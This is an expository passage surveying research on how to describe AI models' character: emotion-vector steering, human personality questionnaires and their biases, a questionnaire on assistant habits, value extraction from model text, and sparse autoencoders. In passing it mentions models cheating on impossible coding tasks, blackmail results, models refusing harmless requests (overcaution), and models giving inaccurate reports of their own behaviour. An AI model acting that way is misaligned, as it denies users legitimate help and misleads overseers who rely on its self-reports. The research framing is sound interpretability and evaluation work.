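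The critic in *The Anthropic Problem* claims that each instance of an AI system has a temperament that is apparent from the first moments and stays consistent during a session. *The Anthropic Problem* reports no data on this. Researchers could test it by starting many conversations with identical prompts, grouping them by their first few replies, and checking whether the groups predict how the model responds to a new topic. They would need to remove the early replies before introducing that topic, because a model may continue in the style of the earlier text. If the groups then stopped predicting the responses, the consistency would have come from the transcript.

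The critic also wants to observe what AI systems do when they are free to express their own states. But models learned to talk about themselves from human writing, and when Claude explained how it did addition, it described the method taught in school, which did not match its activations. A framework based on what models say about themselves could therefore reintroduce human categories.

### What a match with the list can establish

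The steering experiments show that the "desperate" direction has an effect, but not that desperation is the best description of it. Suppose that cheating really depends on another direction *t*, such as persistence, and that *t* is at an angle θ to the "desperate" direction *v*. If both have length 1, then steering by α*v* also moves the activation along *t* by

α cos θ.

At an angle of 45 degrees, about 71% of the push would go along *t*. Steering towards "desperate" would then increase cheating even though *t* was responsible. Checks on new text would not reveal the mistake if desperation and persistence usually appeared together.

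Researchers could separate the two by removing the part of *v* that lies along *t* and steering with what remains. If cheating no longer increased, *t* would be the better explanation. This test requires a candidate for *t*, and a list of emotion words may not contain one. Imported categories can still rule out some alternatives, as the blackmail results did for a simple scale from unpleasant to pleasant.

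An imported list can also help researchers discover where it doesn't fit, as happened when Sofroniew and colleagues searched for lasting emotions. Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, reports another mismatch. He criticises earlier studies of emotion in language models for using texts that named the emotion, since a model could recognise a word such as "devastated" without understanding the situation. His work separates detecting that a text is emotional from identifying which emotion it contains, and finds that language models can do one without the other. Studying emotion led him to this distinction, which a list of emotion names would not have included.

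These discoveries are easiest to make about concepts close to those on the original list. Someone who studies fear may notice that it works differently in a model than in people, but is less likely to notice something unrelated to emotion. Schut and colleagues found new chess concepts because they looked for ones that people did not have.

The mouse research suggests that a fairer way to choose between human and data-driven categories is to compare how well they predict behaviour in new cases. Researchers could record Claude's activations on thousands of programming tasks, some impossible to solve honestly. They could summarise each run first with the 171 emotion readings, then with the same number of measurements derived from the activations without labels. If the unlabelled measurements predicted cheating on new tasks much better, the emotion words would be missing something important.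 If the unlabelled measurements did no better, the objection to human vocabulary would be much weaker, at least for cheating.

Researchers can judge categories by whether people can understand them, as well as by how well they predict behaviour. Datta expects that a deep neural network would predict a mouse's movements better than MoSeq does, but he prefers MoSeq because people can examine its modules and understand them. A researcher might keep the word "desperate" for the same reason if unnamed measurements predicted cheating only slightly better.

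## Human questionnaires and questionnaires built for models

Psychologists have developed questionnaires about personality and values over decades, and researchers can give these to a language model unchanged. This has become the dominant way to describe a model's character, but the results have been poor. Human traits may not be suitable categories for describing models, or a model's answers about itself may be a poor measure of any trait, human or not. Researchers can't determine which explanation is right by having a model rate its own extraversion, because that test relies on both a human trait and self-report.

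### How factor analysis finds a trait

Psychologists look for traits in answers that go together. People who agree that they usually make the first move in social situations also tend to agree that they make friends as soon as they arrive somewhere new. Factor analysis explains such correlations by a few underlying dimensions, or factors. With two factors, a person's answer to item *j*, measured from the average answer, is

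*x*ⱼ = λⱼ₁*f*₁ + λⱼ₂*f*₂ + *e*ⱼ,

where *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the person's positions on the factors and *e*ⱼ is whatever the factors leave unexplained. Each λ is a loading, which measures how strongly the answer depends on that factor. If two items have loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 on the first factor and none on the second, their answers should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Someone then reads the items that load on a factor and gives it a name.

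Exploratory factor analysis searches for the factors, while confirmatory factor analysis measures how well a structure found in earlier research reproduces the correlations in new data. If a questionnaire measures the same traits in models as in people, its items should form the same groups in both.

*Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) checked this with 365 people and three OpenAI models. One questionnaire had 60 items on six personality traits, and the other had 42 items on dark traits, including "I enjoy seeing people hurt". Each model answered about 400 times, at varying levels of randomness.

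GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items every time, which made factor analysis impossible. For GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, the answers on the dark traits had too little in common to suggest any underlying factor. On the six personality traits, the expected structure fitted the human answers only moderately well. For GPT-3.5 Turbo the analysis returned impossible values, including correlations above 1, and for GPT-4 it never reached a solution. Peereboom and colleagues conclude that the questionnaires don't measure similar constructs in these models, and that the constructs may not exist in them.

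That conclusion assumes, as Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge, that each model can be treated as a population and each run as a different respondent. If a model is more like a single person, the test is too strict. Someone who filled in the same questionnaire 400 times would also give slightly different answers each time, and there is no reason why those differences should follow the six traits on which people differ from one another. Studies that compare many models, treating each as one respondent, avoid this problem.

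### A model that agrees with everything

Factor analysis can also find a pattern unrelated to what the items mean. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave models a well-known 50-item Big Five test and found that the models often agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted. Psychologists call this agreement bias, or acquiescence, and detect it by including reversed items, for which agreement indicates less of the trait. On a five-point scale, they score a reversed item as 6 minus the answer.

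Suppose one model answers 4 to every item on an extraversion scale. A second model is consistently extraverted and answers 4 to the ordinary items and 2 to the reversed ones. Their scores will differ only if the questionnaire includes reversed items.

| Items on the scale | Score of the model that always answers 4 | Score of the consistently extraverted model |
|---|---|---|
| None reversed | 4 | 4 |
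| Half reversed | 3 | 4 |
| All reversed | 2 | 4 |

With no reversed items, the two models look equally extraverted. Reversing half the items keeps the bias out of the average but doesn't make the average meaningful. The first model then scores exactly 3, the middle of the scale, and a researcher might report an average personality even though the model's answers didn't depend on the content of the questions.

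Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, turn this idea into a measurement. They treat an answer on a five-point scale as

*x* = 3 + *k*(θ − 3) + *b* + noise,

where θ is the respondent's trait, *b* is the bias, and *k* is 1 for an ordinary item and −1 for a reversed one. If *F* is the average answer to ordinary items and *R* the average raw answer to reversed items, then

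θ = 3 + (*F* − *R*)/2 and *b* = (*F* + *R*)/2 − 3.

This gives a trait score of 3 and a bias of 1 for the model that always answers 4, and a trait score of 4 and no bias for the extraverted model.

The same reasoning shows what makes respondents differ. If they differ mainly in the trait, those with a high *F* will have a low *R*, so the two averages will have a negative correlation across respondents. If they differ mainly in bias, the correlation will be positive. When the correlation is ρ, bias accounts for a share

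(1 + ρ)/2

of the stable differences between respondents. Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 models and compared the results with answers from 20,993 people. For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 among people and +0.68 among models, which puts the share of bias at 9% and 84%. Across all five traits, it was 9–16% for people and 81–90% for models.

"Agreement bias" is too narrow a name, because some models leaned towards the low end of the scale. Five of the 56 models gave the same number to every item. Meyer and colleagues also ruled out the explanation that models misread reversed items containing words such as "not", because the pattern was almost the same without those items.

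The 84% is the share of the differences between models that comes from bias rather than the trait, not the share of any one answer that bias determines. It could be high because the biases are large or because the models hardly differ in the trait. Both seem to be true here, since most models were close to the middle on every trait. The sample also contained many small models. The ten proprietary models were less biased than the open ones. Their typical bias was no larger than a typical person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, but about twice as large on openness and extraversion.

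Bias can also make a poor test look reliable. Psychologists often judge a scale by its internal consistency, which is high when answers to its items rise and fall together. A model that leans towards high numbers produces this pattern on any scale without reversed items. Across 29 scales and tasks, Meyer and colleagues found that the models' internal consistency fell as the proportion of reversed items rose (a correlation of −0.95, against −0.41 for people). On scales with few or no reversed items, Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of reliability, reached 0.85 to 0.96, which researchers would normally take as a sign of a coherent trait. On balanced scales, the average correlation between items fell to near zero.

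Hagendorff and colleagues prefer giving models a task to asking about their character, but tasks can have the same fault. In a lottery task, a model that always picks option B appears to favour risk if B is always the risky option. Meyer and colleagues found larger biases on the measures of risk-taking than on the personality questionnaire. Tasks need an equivalent of reversed items, with the risky option sometimes first and sometimes second.

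### Comparing hundreds of models

In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) took more care over wording than most researchers do. They first checked whether the items in five Big Five questionnaires made sense for a language model. The original human items did not meet their standard, but items adapted for models could. They then gave the best questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families.

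Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores. Scores on four of the five traits also correlated with each other at 0.92 or higher. Two scores that correlate at 0.92 share about 85% of their variance, so a model's score on one of these traits largely predicts its scores on the other three. Even with better wording, the Big Five therefore remained a poor description of how models differ.

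The merged trait may be a tendency to give answers that make a good impression. Zierahn and colleagues found that post-trained models scored higher on socially desirable traits than their base versions. A model that has learned to answer as a pleasant, competent assistant would choose the desirable end of each scale, whether the item concerned kindness or tidiness. The Big Five would then split this one tendency into several scores.

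Such results have led some researchers to reject in principle the use of human questionnaires on models. Earlier in the year, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Aren’t Human*, had compared models' test answers with six defining characteristics of personality and found that the answers fully met none of them. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) likens a model's personality score to the number a heart monitor might display when attached to a robot arm, which has no pulse.

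A model's score on a sexism questionnaire might not reflect anything like a sexist person's attitudes, but it could still be useful for prediction if the models with high scores also wrote sexist text. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2026) examined this possibility in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, using tests of sexism, racism and morality on 17 models of different families and sizes.

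The tests passed some of the usual checks. Scores stayed fairly stable when Jung and colleagues reworded items slightly or changed the punctuation, and tests of related attitudes gave related scores. But the scores became much less reliable when the answer options appeared in a different order, and on none of the three tests did they match the models' behaviour in practical tasks. Agreement between two questionnaires, which psychologists often take as evidence of validity, can also occur because both record the same way of answering questionnaires.

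Song, Choi and colleagues made a similar comparison for personality and values in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology*. They checked eight open models' scores on four established questionnaires against profiles based on text the models generated. Like Jung and colleagues, they conclude that the questionnaires misrepresent the models.

### What human questionnaires can measure

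Researchers had good reason to try human tests on language models. In *AI Psychometrics*, Pellert and colleagues assume that the models inevitably pick up traits, "metaphorically speaking", from the personalities, values and biases of the many people who wrote their training text. Similar reasoning led Sofroniew and colleagues to look for emotion concepts in Claude.

Serapio-García and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence for using human questionnaires on models. They gave two Big Five questionnaires to 18 models, presenting more than half a million items. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, summarises two of their results. For the largest models trained to follow instructions, trait scores correlated at roughly 0.80 to 0.90 with established human benchmarks. When the researchers told a model to take on a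 certain personality, the text it wrote afterwards changed in the expected way.

The second result matters because it connects the questionnaire to behaviour. It also fits with the negative findings, which mostly concern models that nobody has asked to play a part. A model told to be shy works from the same description when it fills in the questionnaire and when it writes a story, so its answers and its story should agree if it understands the description. Frising and Balcells relied on the same ability when they had Llama answer as 406 fictional characters.

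A Big Five test can show how well a model portrays a given kind of person, which would help someone simulate survey respondents or write characters for a game. It is less informative about how the model behaves by default. Meyer and colleagues tested models in their default state because most people use them that way, and they found few differences in personality.

Human questionnaires haven't settled whether a model in its default state has stable dispositions. Meyer and colleagues leave the question open and point out that many items, such as "I like to go to parties", assume a body or a social life. A model might have stable dispositions that nobody has asked about.

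### A questionnaire about what assistants do

Contreras, an independent researcher, wrote a questionnaire about models' habits. He began with 12 kinds of behaviour that AI researchers had already found to vary between models, including flattery, refusing harmless requests and adding caveats. For each, he wrote 20 statements for models to rate from 1 to 5 and five scenarios with a choice of four responses, making 300 items in total. About half of the statements were worded so that agreement indicated less of the behaviour. One statement reads "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". The items describe visible behaviour and avoid words such as "feel" and "enjoy".

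Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation. Contreras ran an exploratory factor analysis on the first 15 runs of the 240 statements and used the other 15 to check the result. He found five factors and kept the 100 statements that clearly belonged to one factor.

To see whether the factors described behaviour, he wrote 20 ordinary user requests, such as asking for restaurant recommendations, and collected five replies to each from every model. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of the 2,500 replies for the five qualities. Three language models rated all 2,500, except that none rated replies from its own developer's models. The last two columns of the table give correlations across the 25 models.

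| Factor | What a high score describes | Self-report and human ratings | Human and model ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user, organises its answers, shows interest | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | Keeps to the request and withholds its own judgement | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | Refuses ambiguous requests and urges caution | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | Gives original, confident and opinionated answers | 0.10 | 0.55 |
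| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, introductions and further offers | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Average | | 0.09 | 0.51 |

People and model judges largely agreed about how the 25 models behaved, but the models' descriptions of themselves were almost unrelated to people's ratings. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, yet people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

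Low correlations can also come from noisy ratings. If a measure has a reliability of *r*, where 1 means no noise, then two measures of exactly the same thing can't be expected to correlate above

√(*r*₁ × *r*₂).

The models' questionnaire scores were nearly free of noise, but the human ratings of verbosity had a reliability of only 0.31, so even a perfect relationship would give a correlation of only about 0.56. The observed correlation of 0.40 is 71% of that. For guardedness, where the ratings were most reliable, the ceiling was about 0.78 and the observed correlation was slightly negative. Noise may therefore obscure a real connection for verbosity, but it doesn't explain the result for guardedness.

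Contreras also counted the words in replies, which requires no raters. Models that described themselves as more verbose didn't reliably write longer replies (a correlation of 0.12). Reply length correlated at 0.44 with human ratings of verbosity and at 0.87 with the model judges' ratings, which suggests that the model judges were mostly reacting to length.

### Where the fault lies

Contreras's questionnaire helps separate the two explanations for the failure of human tests. Its items concern things that assistants plainly do, so the answers can't have failed to predict behaviour because human traits don't fit language models. Vague categories can't fully explain the failure either, because two separate groups of raters recognised most of the same differences. The problem is that models report their own behaviour inaccurately. Claude's account of how it adds numbers was also mistaken, though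 it described an internal process rather than behaviour that anyone can see.

But Contreras's study doesn't rule out that human traits are part of the problem. Zierahn and colleagues found that four of the Big Five merged into one, which is a failure of the categories whether or not the models' answers predict their behaviour. Contreras's study also doesn't show that categories made for models describe behaviour better, because nobody rated the 2,500 replies for extraversion or conscientiousness. If people and model judges agreed just as well about those traits, the Big Five might still be useful for describing what models do, even though it fails when models describe themselves. Other researchers could test this, because Contreras has released the replies.

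The fault may also lie in one form of self-report, the rating of statements from 1 to 5. Such ratings may bring out a way of answering surveys that has little to do with ordinary conversation. The 60 scenario items were meant to cover the same 12 kinds of behaviour as the statements, but asked the models to choose the reply they would be most likely to give. The two sets of answers ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07. A different way of asking might work better, although the scenario results give no reason to assume so.

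With only 25 models, the correlation for each factor is imprecise, and confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models. The average correlation is more precise, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. The behavioural data come from 20 requests, some of which may have given the models little opportunity to be bold or guarded. On the four requests about guardedness, self-report correlated positively with human ratings (0.35), but there were too few ratings to conclude much from this. An earlier version of the paper reported a positive result for guardedness that disappeared when Contreras corrected a scoring mistake. The correction did not change his main conclusion.

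For responsiveness, he found that the models' self-reports had a correlation of 0.53 with model judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings. Differences in length and formatting didn't explain this. The models may share an idea of how a good assistant sounds, which shapes both their self-descriptions and their judgements of others. The evidence is only suggestive, since the difference between the two correlations would not be significant after allowing for tests on all five factors. But it should worry anyone who uses language models to check other language models, because someone who had checked the questionnaire only against model judges would have thought it worked well for responsiveness.

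### How far the five factors come from the data

The factors at least differ from the Big Five. Contreras gave the same models a standard Big Five questionnaire, and none of the 25 correlations between the two sets of scores was statistically significant after he corrected for the number of comparisons. The factors also don't simply repeat the 12 kinds of behaviour he started with, since one factor, responsiveness, combines statements from 11 of the 12.

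The 12 starting points still limit the result. Factor analysis can group the items in a questionnaire but can't add a missing one, so a habit that AI researchers had overlooked would not appear among the factors. Critics make the same objection to the list of 171 emotion words. Contreras's list comes from research on AI systems rather than human psychology, but he fixed it before he collected any answers, so only the grouping came from the data.

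Contreras also had to use judgement in choosing the number of factors. The statistical rule he had planned to use gave 19, many of which seemed to reflect quirks of the method. He compared solutions with five to nine factors and chose five, partly because they were easy to interpret. The five factors explain 31% of the variance in answers to all the statements. In a confirmatory analysis, they scored 0.53 on a common index of fit, where 1 is perfect and researchers often look for at least 0.9. A more lenient analysis, which allowed each statement to depend on several factors, raised this only to 0.65.

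Contreras relies instead on the finding that the same factors came back in the second half of the runs. To compare the halves, he calculated the similarity between a factor's loadings *a*ⱼ in one and *b*ⱼ in the other:

φ = Σ*a*ⱼ*b*ⱼ / √(Σ*a*ⱼ² × Σ*b*ⱼ²).

A similarity of 1 means that the loadings have exactly the same pattern, and all five factors scored at least 0.957. This is good evidence that the structure isn't due to random sampling. But both halves came from the same 25 models, so we can't infer much about whether other models would produce the same factors. When Contreras left out each developer's models in turn, most of the structure remained, but without OpenAI's four models the similarity for verbosity fell to 0.61.

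The five factors also measure how models describe themselves, which the study found to be a poor guide to how they behave. A researcher who wanted categories of behaviour would have to derive them from the replies.

### Values from the models' own text

Ye and Zhang's team at Peking University and its collaborators did something similar for values in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025). They adapted an old idea in psychology, that people develop words for the most important differences between them. Psychologists using this approach collect words from dictionaries, have people rate themselves or others on each one, and look for the underlying factors. The Big Five began with the same idea, as *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality* (2025) explains.

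Ye and colleagues replaced the dictionary with text that language models had written. One program picked out short passages that expressed a value, and a second named the value. When two names meant nearly the same thing, the researchers kept the more frequent one. They then measured how strongly models expressed each value in free text, rather than asking the models to rate themselves. They combined 33 models with 21 prompts that steered them towards particular values, and treated the 693 combinations as respondents. A method related to factor analysis reduced the measurements to five broad values: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality.

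The researchers compared their list with Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which most studies of values in language models use. Schwartz's values come at two levels of detail, with four broad groups or ten narrower types. One comparison tested how well each list accounted for the correlations among the measurements. In another, the researchers tried to predict which of two models would score as safer on a safety test. They gave each model a score *s*, a weighted sum of its values, and estimated the chance that model *i* was safer than model *j* as

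*e*^*s*ᵢ / (*e*^*s*ᵢ + *e*^*s*ⱼ).

| Comparison | Schwartz, four values | Schwartz, ten values | Ye and colleagues, five values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit by one index (CFI, higher is better) | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| Fit by another index (RMSEA, lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Accuracy in predicting the safer model | 81% ± 15 | 74% ± 16 | 87% ± 9 |

The new list of values did better on two of the three measures. Social responsibility, rule-following and rationality were associated with safer models, while risk-taking and self-competence were associated with less safe ones. The researchers also used each list to train a model towards values implied by people's preferences, and the results differed only slightly between lists. Helpfulness, for example, scored 2.16 with the new values and 2.13 with Schwartz's ten.

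The comparison of fit was set up in a way that favours the new list, though. Ye and colleagues derived their five values from half of the measurements and tested them on the other half. Instead of using Schwartz's questionnaire items, they had a program assign the value words from their own list to the Schwartz categories that seemed closest in meaning, and poor matches could have lowered the scores for his list. Even so, none of the lists fitted the data well. The safety result is more interesting because it concerns something outside the list itself, but the margins of error for 81% and 87% overlap widely.

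It is also unclear how much the five values reveal about the models. Every model was tested with 21 prompts that pushed it towards certain values, so the structure may partly reflect how models respond to such prompts, which is again the problem of role play. The vocabulary was human even where the grouping was new, and words such as "equity", "adventure" and "prudence" could easily appear on a list made for people.

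Still, this approach avoids the main weakness that Contreras identified, because it infers values from what models write rather than from how they rate themselves. Its own weakness is that Ye and colleagues deliberately collected passages rich in values, and a model may express other values when someone asks it to fix a spreadsheet. This is a reason to look for values in recorded conversations as well.

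## How categories are extracted from activations without labels

Ye and colleagues built their list of values from text written by language models, but researchers can also look for categories in the activations that produce the text. Most neurons in a language model become active in many unrelated contexts, so no single name fits them. A model may instead represent each concept as a direction across many neurons. A space with thousands of dimensions can contain far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, so a model could represent more concepts than it has neurons.

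In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) assumed that models work this way. They looked for such directions in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model from Anthropic, using a sparse autoencoder, which learns a dictionary of features from unlabelled activations.

### Encoder, decoder and penalty

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to copy another model's activations. It takes an activation *x* and works out how active each feature in its dictionary should be. For feature *i*, the activity is

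*f*ᵢ = max(0, *w*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ).

The encoder of a sparse autoencoder multiplies the activation by a set of weights *w*ᵢ, adds a constant *b*ᵢ, and replaces any negative result with zero. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) treats a sparse autoencoder as a set of probes without known labels.

The other part, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from the active features:

*x̂* = *b*₀ + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ.

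Each feature has a direction *d*ᵢ. To produce the copy *x̂*, the decoder multiplies each direction by the activity the encoder set for its feature, then adds the results and a constant *b*₀.

Training adjusts the weights, constants and directions to minimise the average of

|*x* − *x̂*|² + λ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ|*d*ᵢ|.

The squared distance |*x* − *x̂*|² is the reconstruction loss, which is small when the copy is accurate. The rest is the sparsity penalty, which rises with the activity of the features. Templeton and colleagues multiply each activity by the length of its direction, |*d*ᵢ|, because otherwise the network could avoid the penalty by using tiny activities and very long directions. Researchers choose λ, and a larger value leaves fewer features active and makes the copies less accurate. Some versions have no penalty and keep only the *K* most active features.

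The decoder's formula resembles that of factor analysis, which also expresses measurements as weighted sums. But factor analysis uses a few factors to explain everyone's answers, whereas a sparse autoencoder can have more features than the activation has dimensions, with only a few active at a time. The reason, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, is that a large collection of texts covers many concepts, but a single sentence contains very few.

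Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any token, and the reconstructions made from them accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving roughly 12 million that were.

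### Three patterns in two dimensions

A small example shows what this method can find that a list might miss. Suppose that an activation has only two numbers, and that three patterns lie in the plane at 120 degrees to one another:

*a* = (1, 0), *b* = (−0.5, 0.866), *c* = (−0.5, −0.866).

A researcher whose list contains only A and B could build a probe by subtracting one pattern from the other:

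*a* − *b* = (1.5, −0.866).

This probe works well for the patterns on the list, with a reading of 1.5 on *a* and −1.5 on *b*. On *c* it gives

1.5 × (−0.5) + (−0.866) × (−0.866) = −0.75 + 0.75 = 0.

If C were ten times as strong, the reading would still be 0, the same as if no pattern were present. The researcher could test the probe on thousands of examples of A and B without learning that C exists.

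Principal component analysis (PCA) is a common way to look for structure without a list. It finds the axis along which the data vary most, then the axis at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Suppose that the three patterns occur equally often, one at a time and at the same strength. The variance along an axis at angle φ is then

[cos² φ + cos²(φ − 120°) + cos²(φ − 240°)] / 3 = 1/2.

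The variance is the same in every direction, so the pair of axes PCA returns is arbitrary. If the three patterns occurred with unequal frequency, PCA would pick out particular axes, but two axes at right angles still couldn't match three patterns 120 degrees apart.

A sparse dictionary with three features can match them. It uses *a*, *b* and *c* as both the encoder's weights and the decoder's directions, and all its constants are zero. When pattern A occurs, the encoder calculates *a* · *a* = 1, *b* · *a* = −0.5 and *c* · *a* = −0.5, then replaces the negative numbers with zero. Only the feature for A is active, and the copy is exact. The same happens with B and C.

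This dictionary is better than others that copy the patterns equally well because its penalty is lower. Four features pointing right, left, up and down could also rebuild every pattern, but *b* would then need 0.5 of "left" and 0.866 of "up", for a penalty of 1.366λ. When *b* has its own feature, the penalty is only λ. No dictionary can copy it exactly with a smaller penalty, because the total penalty for an exact copy is at least λ times the length of the pattern.

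This success depends on the assumption that few patterns occur together. If A and B always appeared at the same time, the activation would be

*a* + *b* = (0.5, 0.866),

which also has length 1. Separate features for A and B would cost 2λ, while one feature for the pair would cost λ. Training would favour the single feature, and researchers would see one category where there were two. If all three patterns occurred together at equal strength, they would cancel out to (0, 0), and no method could find them in the activations. So a method that works without a list still relies on an assumption about the kind of structure it will find.

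Training may not find a good dictionary even when one exists. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading designs on artificial data built from known features. Three of the designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, even though their copies of the data explained about 71% of its variance. An accurate copy is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary contains the right features.

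### Naming a feature and testing the name

Templeton and colleagues named features by looking at the texts that activated each one most strongly. The texts that most strongly activated feature 31,164,353 in their largest dictionary were almost all about the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature was also active on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several other languages, and on pictures of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the dictionary only on text.

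Another feature became active on the misspelled variable name "rihgt" in a computer program. From this example alone, the researchers might have called it a feature for typing mistakes. But it did not respond to misspellings in ordinary English, and it did respond to division by zero and to invalid inputs, so they called it a feature for errors in code.

To test a name, researchers can steer the model with the feature. Templeton and colleagues fixed a feature's activity at a chosen value α and kept the part of the activation that the autoencoder had failed to copy. This amounts to replacing *x* with

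*x* + (α − *f*ᵢ)*d*ᵢ,

which is ordinary steering along the feature's direction. When they set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest normal activity, the model described itself as the bridge. With the code-error feature set to a high value, it invented an error message for a program that had no errors. With a strongly negative value, it predicted what a faulty program would have produced without the fault. These effects support the names better than the lists of texts do, because the researchers had chosen the names before steering.

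A feature can miss examples of the concept it is named after. Templeton and colleagues found it much easier to check that the concept was present when a feature was active than to check that the feature was active whenever the concept was present. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found a feature in Google's Gemma 2 9B that identified English sentences containing the phrase "living room" almost perfectly but wasn't active on the French translation of the phrase. Someone who had read only English examples would have thought the feature represented living rooms in general.

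Since nobody can inspect millions of features by hand, researchers usually ask a language model to name them. They show it texts where a feature's activity is high and texts where it is low, and ask what the first group has in common. To score the name, they have a language model mark which new texts contain the concept, then compare its answers with the feature's activity. The names can be badly wrong. In Kantamneni and colleagues' study, one feature was very good at recognising Italian subjects, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

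In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) try to correct such mistakes by having a language model test its own guesses. For each proposed name, the model writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar texts that should not, then revises the name if the results don't match it. A feature first described as expressing knowledge about technology and troubleshooting turned out to respond mainly to informal French.

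Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a revised name beat the original for about 64% to 83% of features, depending on the language model. But they compared one original name with up to four revisions. With four revisions, a random ranking would put a revised name first 80% of the time, so these percentages are weak evidence of improvement. Examples such as the French feature are more convincing.

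Learned dictionaries also lack features for some concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. Rare concepts were the least likely to have a feature. Roughly, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion active features. A model can still represent a concept that has no feature of its own. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City, but a researcher who searched the dictionary for New York City would not find it.

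### Hiding the answers

It is hard to judge whether a method finds unknown categories, because nobody has the correct answers. Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore tested whether a sparse autoencoder could recover known categories that they had withheld from training. They trained one with 16,384 features on activations from DINOv3, an image model. They then searched for the feature that best matched each type of object in a different set of pictures, where annotators had marked objects such as people and toilets.

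They compared the autoencoder with three older methods. K-means sorts activations into clusters, PCA finds the axes along which activations vary most, and semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (SemiNMF) rebuilds activations by adding learned directions together with no negative weights.

| Method | Average precision | Share of object types with a good match | Purity of the strongest examples |
|---|---|---|---|
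| K-means | 0.031 | 2.6% | 0.795 |
| PCA | 0.093 | 7.9% | 0.612 |
| SemiNMF | 0.088 | 7.9% | 0.696 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.224 | 26.4% | 0.748 |

Average precision is high when the parts of pictures that activate a feature most are the parts that show the object. Beattie and colleagues count a match as good if its average precision is at least 0.3. Purity depends only on the 16 parts of pictures that activate each feature most. K-means did best on purity, but a cluster can be pure and still miss most examples of an object. The best k-means cluster for people picked out roads.

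The autoencoder beat PCA partly because it had more candidates. Beattie and colleagues chose the best match for each object from 16,384 autoencoder features, but from only 256 PCA axes. But k-means had as many clusters as the autoencoder had features and did much worse, so the number of candidates can't explain the whole difference.

A newer type of sparse autoencoder produced good matches for 57.6% of the object types, but only 9.2% when the researchers used activations from another image model, Perception Encoder. The method's success therefore depends heavily on the model. The researchers also used labelled pictures to choose the best layer and autoencoder. Someone looking for unknown categories would have no such labels and might choose a worse layer or autoencoder.

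The researchers then used photographs of fish and found good matches for seven of the ten body parts experts had marked. Parts that took up little of the pictures were harder to recover, much as rare words were less likely to have features in Claude.

Their last test came closer to scientific practice. Some species of *Heliconius* butterfly have evolved to look almost identical, and biologists distinguish them by small differences in their wings. Beattie and colleagues ranked features by how well they separated two mimics, using the score

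2 × |*P* − 0.5|,

where *P* is the chance that a feature is more active on a random picture of one butterfly than on a random picture of the other. A score of 0 means that the feature doesn't separate them, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly. For all three pairs of butterflies in the test, the highest-ranked feature matched a trait that biologists already used, such as the shape of the rays on the hindwing. So did 60% to 100% of the top five. One picture that seemed to have the wrong rays for its species turned out to have the wrong species label.

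Ranking the features required species labels, but nobody had to describe the traits. This is encouraging for using the same approach with language models, where researchers might know which runs involved cheating but not what distinguished them. However, the test used images, and a butterfly expert among the researchers decided which features matched known traits. An expert may recognise a familiar trait more easily than a new one, and Beattie and colleagues say that finding new traits remains future work.

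### When the concept is already known

Sparse autoencoders have done much worse in tests where researchers name the concept first. Kantamneni and colleagues trained some probes directly on activations and others on the most relevant features from a sparse autoencoder. They compared the two kinds on 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a headline had appeared on a front page or whether a named athlete played basketball.

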